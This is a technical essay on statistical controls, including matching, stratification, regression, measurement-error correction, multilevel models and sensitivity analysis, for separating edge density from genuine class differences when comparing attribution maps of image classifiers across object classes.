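The design also helps compare object classes. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so on average a bird and a backpack have the same background edges, except for those each one covers. A researcher could match the backgrounds more closely by pasting each object into the same scene, at the same position and covering the same area. The objects' outlines and textures would still differ, but the crowd behind a stall or the sky behind a bird could no longer explain the difference between the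 classes' attribution maps.

### Animate and inanimate regions of one photograph

Comparing two regions of a photograph is a weaker control than comparing two targets, because each region has its own edges. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) compared attention to people and animals with attention to inanimate objects in 2,619 COCO photographs that contained both. The maps came from attention rollout on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Knights divided the attention in each region by the region's area to get an attention density.

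| Map | Animate | Inanimate | Average difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ViT-B/16 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.021 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned on human attention | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.029 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on shuffled human attention | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.025 | 0.17 |
| People | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.077 | 0.29 |

The effect size is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across photographs. With 2,619 photographs, the original model's higher density in animate regions is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference is small. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an effect size of 0.16 means the animate region had the higher density in only about 56 per cent of photographs.

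The study adjusted for area but not for edges. People and animals may have sharper outlines or more texture than the tables and cars around them, and may be nearer the centre of the picture. In a separate analysis of 3,068 photographs, the original model gave slightly more attention per pixel to large objects than to small ones (effect size 0.06). Knights did not match the animate and inanimate objects by size, so the size effect could have increased or reduced the animacy result.

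A simple check would be to calculate the density of a Sobel edge map in the same regions. If edges were also about 7 per cent denser in animate regions, they could explain the difference in the model's attention. If edges were less dense there, a simple tendency to attend to edges could not explain it.

Even after such a check, the result would concern attention, not attribution. An attention weight controls how much of one patch's information reaches another, but the effect on the class score also depends on that information, which attention rollout ignores. For example, one patch might have an attention weight of 0.5 and carry information worth 0.2 points to the "bird" score, so it contributes 0.1. Another might have a weight of 0.1 but carry information worth −3 points, so it contributes −0.3. The second patch gets less attention but has three times the effect, in the opposite direction.

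Fine-tuning on human attention also changed the maps without measurably changing accuracy on ImageNet. The two models may have made different mistakes, so their similar accuracy does not prove that they reached their decisions in the same way. But a difference in attention between two kinds of object does not by itself show that the model classifies them differently.

### Matching photographs

A researcher who wants to compare real bird photographs with real stall photographs can pair those with similar object size, object position and edge density, measured separately for the object and the background. For each possible pair of a bird picture $i$ and a stall picture $j$, she can calculate

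$$D(i,j)=\sqrt{\sum_k\left(\frac{z_{ik}-z_{jk}}{s_k}\right)^2}$$

where $z_{ik}$ is the value of variable $k$ for picture $i$, and $s_k$ is its standard deviation. Dividing by $s_k$ prevents a variable with large numbers, such as distance from the centre in pixels, from dominating the match.

She then pairs the pictures with the smallest distances between them and rejects any pair that differs on any variable by more than a chosen limit, such as 0.2 standard deviations. She should do this before looking at the attribution maps, so that the results can't influence the choice of pairs. She then checks that the two matched sets have similar averages and ranges on every variable, and calculates the class gap from the differences within pairs.

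Matching on the amount of edge does not make the edges equivalent. A bird and a stall can have the same edge density even if the bird's edges are feathers and the stall's are price cards. If the model relies more on contours for birds, some of that difference should remain in the gap after matching. But matching equalizes the amount of edge, so it removes any part of the model's effect that arises because birds have more useful contours.

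The researcher has to leave out photographs that have no match in the other class. In a hypothetical example, edge density ranges from 2 to 12 per cent in 200 bird pictures and from 10 to 40 per cent in 200 stall pictures. Only 20 bird pictures and 10 stall pictures fall between 10 and 12 per cent, so the researcher gets at most ten pairs. If the differences in concentration within pairs have a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95 per cent interval for the average difference is about 6 points either side with ten pairs, compared with about 1 point with 200.

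The ten pairs also include only birds in unusually busy surroundings and unusually plain stalls, so a gap of zero among them would not show that the model treats typical birds and typical stalls alike. Matching on object size can be just as restrictive for classes as different as spider webs and swimming trunks.

The researcher should therefore report how many photographs she dropped from each class and how they differ from the ones she kept. She could also collect new photographs, such as birds among reeds or stalls against a bare wall. Regression can keep the unmatched photographs, but where the classes do not overlap, the result depends on an assumed relationship instead of a comparison.

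### A stratified comparison

A researcher can also divide the photographs into groups, or strata, with similar edge density instead of pairing them, and compare the classes within each group. In this hypothetical example, 80 per cent of class A's photographs and 20 per cent of class B's have few edges. The attribution summary could be any average, such as the average share of attribution that falls on the object.

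| | Class A: share of pictures | Class A: summary | Class B: share of pictures | Class B: summary | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-edge pictures | 80 per cent | 0.60 | 20 per cent | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| High-edge pictures | 20 per cent | 0.40 | 80 per cent | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| All pictures | 100 per cent | 0.56 | 100 per cent | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The overall averages are $0.8\times0.60+0.2\times0.40=0.56$ for class A and $0.2\times0.58+0.8\times0.38=0.42$ for class B, a raw gap of 0.14. Within each stratum, the gap is only 0.02. The other 0.12 comes from the different mix of pictures. Low-edge pictures score 0.20 higher than high-edge pictures in both classes, and their share is 60 percentage points higher in class A, which adds $0.6\times0.20=0.12$ to the gap.

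This division is exact here because the gap is the same in both strata. If class A scored 0.64 in low-edge pictures, the gaps would be 0.06 and 0.02, and the raw gap would be 0.172. Averaging the gaps using class A's mix of pictures gives 0.052, which leaves 0.120 for edge composition. Using class B's mix gives an average of 0.028 and leaves 0.144 for edge composition. Both calculations are valid, so a report should give the gap in each stratum and say which mix it used for the average.

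The 0.12 of the gap assigned to edge composition may include the effects of other differences, because low-edge pictures may also have larger or more central objects. The remaining 0.02 could still come from edges, because the strata are broad. If the low-edge group includes everything below 15 per cent, class A might average 5 per cent within it and class B 10 per cent. Narrower strata reduce this problem but leave fewer pictures in each.

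Detecting the remaining gap also takes more pictures than detecting the raw gap. With 100 pictures per class and a standard deviation of 0.10 within each stratum, weighting the two strata equally gives a 95 per cent interval of about −0.015 to 0.055. One-to-one matching within the strata would keep only 40 pictures from each class and widen the interval to about −0.024 to 0.064. Even with the stratified average, which uses every picture, the researcher would need about 300 pictures per class for an interval centred on 0.02 to exclude zero.

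## Statistical adjustment and how much class variation it can rule out

Regression can use every photograph to adjust the difference between classes for edges. But if it assumes the wrong relationship between edges and the attribution summary, the adjustment can leave a false difference or remove a real one.

### What the class coefficient means

For photograph $i$, let $Y_i$ be the attribution summary. Let $C_i$ be 1 for a bird and 0 for a market stall, and let $E_i$ be the edge density. The simplest regression is

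$$Y_i=\alpha+\gamma C_i+\beta E_i+\varepsilon_i$$

The class coefficient $\gamma$ is the expected difference between a bird picture and a stall picture with the same edge density. Least squares estimates it as

$$\hat\gamma=(\bar Y_{\text{bird}}-\bar Y_{\text{stall}})-\hat\beta\,(\bar E_{\text{bird}}-\bar E_{\text{stall}})$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the slope between edge density and the summary within the classes. In practice, a researcher would include separate terms for edges on the object, along its outline and in the background, each with its own slope.

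In a constructed example, the summary averages 0.56 for birds and 0.42 for stalls, as it did in the stratified comparison, so the raw gap is 0.14. Edge density averages 10 per cent for birds and 30 per cent for stalls, and within each class the summary falls by 0.05 for every 10-point increase in edge density. The 20-point difference in edge density accounts for 0.10 of the raw gap, which leaves an adjusted gap of 0.04.

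This calculation assumes that both classes have the same slope. Suppose the summary falls by 0.02 per 10 points for birds and by 0.08 for stalls. The average slope is still 0.05, so the regression still gives 0.04. But the gap is −0.02 among pictures with 10 per cent edge density and 0.10 among those with 30 per cent. Adding a term to the regression that multiplies class by edge density would reveal the difference in slopes, and the researcher would then need to state the edge density at which she compares the classes.

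The regression also assumes a straight-line relationship with edge density, which can create a gap between classes even when no model is involved. In the constructed maps that give edge pixels a score of 10 and others 1, the top 5 per cent of pixels hold 26.3 per cent of the total at the birds' edge density of 10 per cent, and 13.5 per cent at the stalls' density of 30 per cent. The raw gap is 12.8 points, all of it due to edge density. The true relationship is a curve that is steeper at the birds' density than at the stalls'. If edge density varies slightly and equally within each class, the regression uses the average of the two slopes and attributes 15.8 points to edges, which leaves an adjusted gap of about −3 points. A researcher can check for this error by running the same regression on edge maps, where any remaining gap shows that the equation has the wrong shape.

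### The closest published study

A search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that adjusts for edges when measuring the gap in attribution between object classes. A single search can miss work, but this adjustment has no obvious test case on ordinary photographs.

The closest study, *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026), tested whether attribution maps locate cancers less well in mammograms of dense breasts, whose tissue looks white and can hide a tumour. It used 1,345 views with a malignant lesion, from 751 patients, and three types of convolutional network. Its main score compares attribution per pixel inside the lesion with attribution per pixel in the rest of the breast. The score is in bits, and each bit is a factor of two. A negative gap between dense and non-dense breasts means that the maps are worse in dense breasts.

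| Method | Raw gap | Adjusted, same slopes for all methods | Adjusted, separate slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 | −0.19 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 | −0.24 |

The adjustment accounts for case differences such as lesion size, breast size and lesion type. Lesion type accounted for most of the change. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 59 per cent of lesions in dense breasts and 32 per cent in other breasts, and they scored 1.81 bits lower than solid masses. This difference in mix alone would produce a gap of about 0.5 bits, just as a different mix of low-edge and high-edge pictures produced a gap in the stratified example.

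The choice between shared and separate slopes matters most for occlusion. Jaheen's main analysis assumed that each factor affects all three methods equally, and only occlusion showed a clear gap, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.00 to −0.12. A statistical test strongly favoured separate slopes for each method. With those slopes, occlusion's interval was −0.71 to 0.23, which includes zero. Jaheen added them after the main analysis, so this result is exploratory, but it is reason enough not to treat occlusion's gap as established.

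Jaheen also used a control similar to an edge map. This control marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings, without using the classifier. Its gap was −0.44 bits, smaller than the raw gap for every attribution method, but only the difference for occlusion was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Networks with random weights showed no gap. These results suggest that the raw gaps did not come from the images alone.

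### Dividing the explained variation

Researchers often report how much of the variation in a summary each factor explains ($R^2$). In a constructed example, class alone explains 0.20 of the variation in concentration, edge measures alone explain 0.25, and both together explain 0.30.

| Part of the variation | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Class alone | 0.30 − 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Edges alone | 0.30 − 0.20 | 0.10 |
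| Class or edges, impossible to assign | 0.20 + 0.25 − 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Neither | 1 − 0.30 | 0.70 |

Class could therefore account for anything from 5 to 20 per cent of the variation. Class and edges share the remaining 0.15 because bird pictures and stall pictures differ in edges, and no calculation on these data can divide it between them. Software that enters the variables in sequence assigns all of it to whichever comes first, so readers of a report that lists only "class: 0.20" or "class: 0.05" aren't told that the figure depends on this order.

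These shares also don't show how much of the class gap remains. The variation explained by class falls by three quarters here, from 0.20 to 0.05, but the gap need not shrink by the same proportion. With a single edge measure, the three $R^2$ values are consistent with two different situations. If the correlation between class and edge density is 0.51 in absolute value, the adjusted gap is 58 per cent of the raw gap. If it is 0.98, so that the classes hardly overlap in edge density, the adjusted gap is 2.6 times as large as the raw gap and has the opposite sign. A report should give the adjusted gap, with its interval, alongside the shares.

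Most of the variation may come from neither factor. In *CREG*, Tan, Feng and Du (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures, such as whether a cup is to the left of a bottle. They measured how attribution was distributed by direction around one of the two objects. In a controlled comparison, changing the direction between the objects explained 1.3 per cent of the variation, and changing location explained 6.9 per cent. They report that image identity dominated the variation, but give no figure.

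They also express the two factors as shares of their combined total, 15.9 and 84.1 per cent. Location explained less than 7 per cent of the variation in the maps, but anyone who saw only those shares might think it explained most of it. The same mistake is easy to make with class and edges. In the constructed example, edges account for two thirds of the variation that can be assigned to a single factor, but only a tenth of the total.

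The *CREG* results are about spatial relations, so they do not show how much object class would explain. They do give a reason not to treat "image identity" as an explanation, because it includes edges, object size, lighting and everything else that differs between pictures.

### When the edge measure is imperfect

Adjusting for a poor measure of edges removes only part of their effect. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In 120 simulated days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. These ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variation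 reflected the true temperature.

We can work out the size of the false gap for two classes. Suppose the summary depends on the true edge quantity $E$ with slope $\beta$ and does not depend on class at all. The researcher measures $W=E+u$, where the error $u$ is unrelated to $E$ and has the same average in both classes. Within a class, the slope of the summary on $W$ is

$$\beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(E)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)}=\beta\lambda$$

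where $\lambda$ is the within-class reliability. The measured difference in edges between the classes is still the true difference $\Delta$, on average. The regression therefore subtracts $\lambda\beta\Delta$ from a raw gap of $\beta\Delta$ and leaves

$$\hat\gamma=(1-\lambda)\,\beta\Delta$$

If edges cause the entire gap of 0.14 and the edge measure has a reliability of 0.7, the adjusted gap is $0.14\times0.3=0.042$, even though class has no effect. The adjusted gap of 0.04 in the earlier example could therefore come entirely from error in measuring edges. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same slope in both classes, and it fails if the measurement error differs between classes. For example, a detector that misses the soft edges of blurred backgrounds would undercount edges mainly in the bird pictures.

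Adding photographs makes the false gap look more certain without reducing it. Suppose that edge density has a standard deviation of 10 points within each class and that the summary has a residual standard deviation of 0.10 after the regression. With 50 photographs per class, the 95 per cent interval around the false gap runs from about −0.01 to 0.10, so the researcher would probably not claim a difference. With 1,000 per class, it runs from 0.03 to 0.05, and the false gap looks firmly established. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's cases, with 30,000 observations, weak correlations and a reliability of 0.4, a standard test gave a false positive 76 per cent of the time. With a reliability of 0.8, the rate was still 25 per cent, instead of the intended 5.

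Westfall and Yarkoni also found that such errors were most common at moderate reliability. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this pattern comes from assuming that the predictor and the control variable are equally unreliable. If the predictor has no error, a less reliable control always leaves a larger false association. Class labels are usually close to error-free, so improving the edge measure is worthwhile however unreliable it is to begin with.

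Reliability is hard to estimate for edges. An edge detector gives the same number every time it runs on a picture, so repeating the measurement would suggest a reliability of 1. The error is the difference between the edges the detector counts and the edges that affect the attribution map. The researcher could measure edges with two detectors and correlate the results within each class. If the two made independent errors of equal size, the correlation would equal the reliability. But the Sobel and Canny detectors both start from brightness gradients and share many mistakes, so their correlation is likely to overstate the reliability.

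The researcher also has to calculate the reliability within each class, because a large difference in edge density between two classes raises the correlation across all pictures. A measure with a reliability of 0.7 within each class can reach 0.9 overall, and using 0.9 in the formula would predict a false gap of 0.014 instead of 0.042.

### Adjusting away part of the finding

Adjustment can also remove a real difference. In a constructed example, the raw gap of 0.14 has three sources. Twigs, crates and other background edges contribute 0.05 through the attribution method. The model's greater use of outlines for birds contributes 0.06, and other differences in how it treats the two classes contribute 0.03. The model's treatment of the classes therefore accounts for 0.09.

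If the researcher adjusts for all edges, she may get only 0.03, because the outlines are a mediator. If she adjusts only for background edges, she gets 0.09, which is correct here. It would be wrong if the model recognised some birds partly by the reeds behind them, because some background edges would then be mediators too.

The regression data cannot show which adjustment is right. Zoh and colleagues point out that a model in which $Z$ affects both $X$ and $Y$ produces the same correlations as one in which $X$ affects $Z$, which then affects $Y$. The test for an association between $X$ and $Y$ after controlling for $Z$ is also the same. Deciding whether $Z$ is a confounder or a mediator requires other evidence, such as how much the class scores fall after edge suppression.

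Jaheen dealt with the same uncertainty by reporting more than one adjustment. Density can hide certain lesions, so it may affect which types of lesion doctors detect. If so, adjusting for lesion type removes part of the effect of density. An exploratory analysis therefore adjusted only for breast size, the angle of the view and a marker of the scanner or site, which density could not have caused. The Grad-CAM gap was −0.51 bits after this adjustment and −0.15 after the full one. A comparison of birds and stalls could similarly report the raw gap, the gap adjusted for background edges and the gap adjusted for all edges. If these were 0.14, 0.09 and 0.03, readers could see how much the conclusion depends on the role of outlines.

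### Using another model's maps as the control

Some studies control for another model's attribution maps instead of a measure of the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that tests whether a classifier relies on a cue such as a person's sex. OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, ranks the regions by average attribution, and takes each region's median rank across all images to form a rank profile for the model.

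The method compares three models. In an experiment with photographs of faces, the test model learned to recognise blond hair from data in which nearly all blond people were women and nearly all non-blond people were men. A second model learned to recognise gender, and a baseline model learned hair colour from more balanced data. Achara and colleagues regressed the rank profiles of the test model and the gender model on that of the baseline, then correlated the residuals. This partial correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the network and the choice of regions. It was 0.76 to 0.92 in a similar experiment with chest X-rays, and 0.89 for brain scans.

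A high value means that the test model and the gender model favour the same regions beyond what the baseline model explains. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces. The test pictures did not change, so this is good evidence that the correlation responds to what the model learned.

OSCAR does not adjust for edges. It uses Sobel maps only as one way of drawing the regions. A researcher could add an edge profile by ranking the regions by edge density and regressing the other profiles on it. In a constructed example, the rank profiles of two classes have a correlation of 0.80 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.70 with the edge profile. Their partial correlation is

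$$\frac{0.80-0.70\times0.70}{1-0.70^2}=0.61$$

so the classes' maps remain similar beyond the edges they share. But the regions have to correspond from picture to picture, as they do in cropped faces or aligned brain scans. The upper left corner of one bird photograph has little in common with that of another. Ranks also discard the size of differences, so this method cannot show how large a class gap is.

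For ordinary photographs, it may be more useful to adjust for how concentrated each picture's map is in randomized networks. The researcher would calculate this concentration with several such networks and include the average in the regression in place of edge density. The average reflects how the attribution method responds to edges, so it should be closer than edge density to what affects the map. Adjusting for it can still remove part of a real effect, because pictures with strong outlines may get similar maps from random and trained networks.

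### Why many photographs do not replace many classes

Even a precise comparison of birds and market stalls is weak evidence about animals and artefacts in general. Studies report differences between such broad categories. For example, *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (2024) compared a network's importance heatmaps with predictions of where people would look, and found that the two overlapped most for animals and least for vegetables. To generalise to all animals, a researcher has to know how much one kind of animal differs from another.

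A multilevel model includes this variation. For picture $i$ of class $j$,

$$Y_{ij}=\mu+\gamma K_j+\beta E_{ij}+u_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $K_j$ is 1 for animals and 0 for artefacts, and $u_j$ is the amount by which class $j$ differs from the rest of its category. If $u_j$ has standard deviation $\tau$ and individual pictures have standard deviation $\sigma$, then with $J$ classes per category and $n$ pictures per class, the standard error of the category gap is

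$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{J}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)}$$

before any adjustment for edges. More pictures reduce only the second term. The table uses constructed values of $\tau=0.06$ and $\sigma=0.10$, with 10,000 pictures per category in every row.

| Classes per category | Pictures per class | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.085 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.038 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.012 |

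Treating all the pictures as independent would give a standard error below 0.002 in every row. With one class per category, a gap of 0.04 could then appear highly significant even though the true standard error is twice the gap. The multilevel model cannot correct this, because one class per category gives no information about $\tau$.

The classes also need to be varied. Fifty classes that are mostly dog breeds provide less information than fifty different kinds of animal, because breeds have similar shapes and people photograph them in similar ways. The researcher can add another level to the model for groups of related classes. If she uses several networks, the networks need a level too. In Jaheen's study, Grad-CAM gaps varied as much between training runs of the same architecture as between architectures.

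The slope relating the summary to edge density can differ within and between classes. The within-class slope shows how the summary differs when one bird picture has more edges than another. The between-class slope shows whether classes with more edges on average have different summaries, perhaps because they also have smaller objects. The researcher can estimate both by including each class's average edge density and each picture's deviation from that average as separate predictors. The between-class slope then depends on one average per class, so with five classes per category she would fit it to ten points.

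Such comparisons have rarely used any statistical inference. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023) notes that most earlier studies of human and network attention maps compared only average similarities. It suggests linear mixed models, another name for models of this type, to account for variation between images and between people.

### Confounders that the regression leaves out

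Pictures with the same edge density can still differ in object size, position and colour, and the model may be more confident about some than others. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an omitted variable would have to be to explain the remaining gap between classes. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, express the bias from omitting a variable as its impact times its imbalance. The impact is how much the attribution summary changes with the variable, and the imbalance is how much the variable differs between the classes after adjustment.

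Suppose an adjusted gap of 0.04 remains between birds and stalls, and that at equal edge density birds cover 10 percentage points more of the picture. If each extra point raises the summary by 0.004, object size accounts for the whole gap, since $10\times0.004=0.04$. Object size, position and colour are easy to measure in a dataset with object masks, so the researcher should add them to the regression. She can use sensitivity analysis for variables that are harder to measure, such as lighting, or when the dataset has no masks.

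Impact and imbalance depend on the units of the omitted variable, which is awkward if nobody knows what the variable is. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore express both as shares of the remaining variation. Their robustness value is the share that a confounder would have to explain, both in the class label and in the summary, to reduce the adjusted gap to zero:

$$\mathrm{RV}=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right),\qquad f^2=\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}$$

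Here $R^2$ is the share that class explains of the variation left after adjusting for edges. The researcher can also calculate $f$ from ordinary regression output by dividing the $t$-value of the class coefficient by the square root of the degrees of freedom. Cinelli and Hazlett note that the bias formula holds whether or not the regression has a causal meaning. This matters here because they write about the effects of treatments, and class is not a treatment that anyone can apply to a photograph.

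In the constructed variance example, edges leave 0.75 of the total variation in concentration unexplained and class explains 0.05 of the total, so $R^2=0.05/0.75=0.067$ and the robustness value is 0.23. A confounder that explained 23 per cent of the remaining variation in both class and concentration would eliminate the gap, and one that explained less than 23 per cent of each could not. A confounder that explained all the remaining variation in concentration would need to explain only 6.7 per cent of the remaining variation in class to eliminate the gap.

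The researcher needs a benchmark to judge whether 23 per cent is high. Suppose she thinks that an omitted variable, such as lighting, could explain at most 10 per cent of the remaining variation in class and 15 per cent of the remaining variation in concentration. The bias would then be at most 48 per cent of the adjusted gap, so at least half of the gap would remain. Cinelli and Hazlett give a formal way to base such limits on a variable already in the regression. In their example, a survey about violence in Darfur, the robustness value was 13.9 per cent. They considered gender probably the main influence on who was targeted within a village. A confounder as strong as gender would have explained 1 per cent of the remaining variation in who was harmed and 12 per cent of that in attitudes to peace, which is too little to eliminate the estimated effect.

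The robustness value depends on the amount of variation that class explains, so collecting more photographs does not raise it. It also covers mistakes in the equation, because edge structure that the detector missed and any curve that the straight line did not fit are both omitted variables.

These comparisons can be misleading if the omitted variable is related to those in the regression, as object size is to edge density. Cinelli and Hazlett's limits apply to the part of the confounder that the measured variables don't explain, which is harder to reason about than object size as a whole. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that some earlier methods of sensitivity analysis can lead to wrong conclusions when the controls are correlated with the omitted variables.

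Model confidence comes from the model, so adjusting for it could remove part of the effect under study. For example, a network may be more confident about birds because it has learned more about them. In the mammogram study, also adjusting for the classifier's confidence and whether it was correct changed each gap by only about 0.1 bits. When the change is larger, the researcher should report the gap with and without adjusting for confidence, as she would for outlines.
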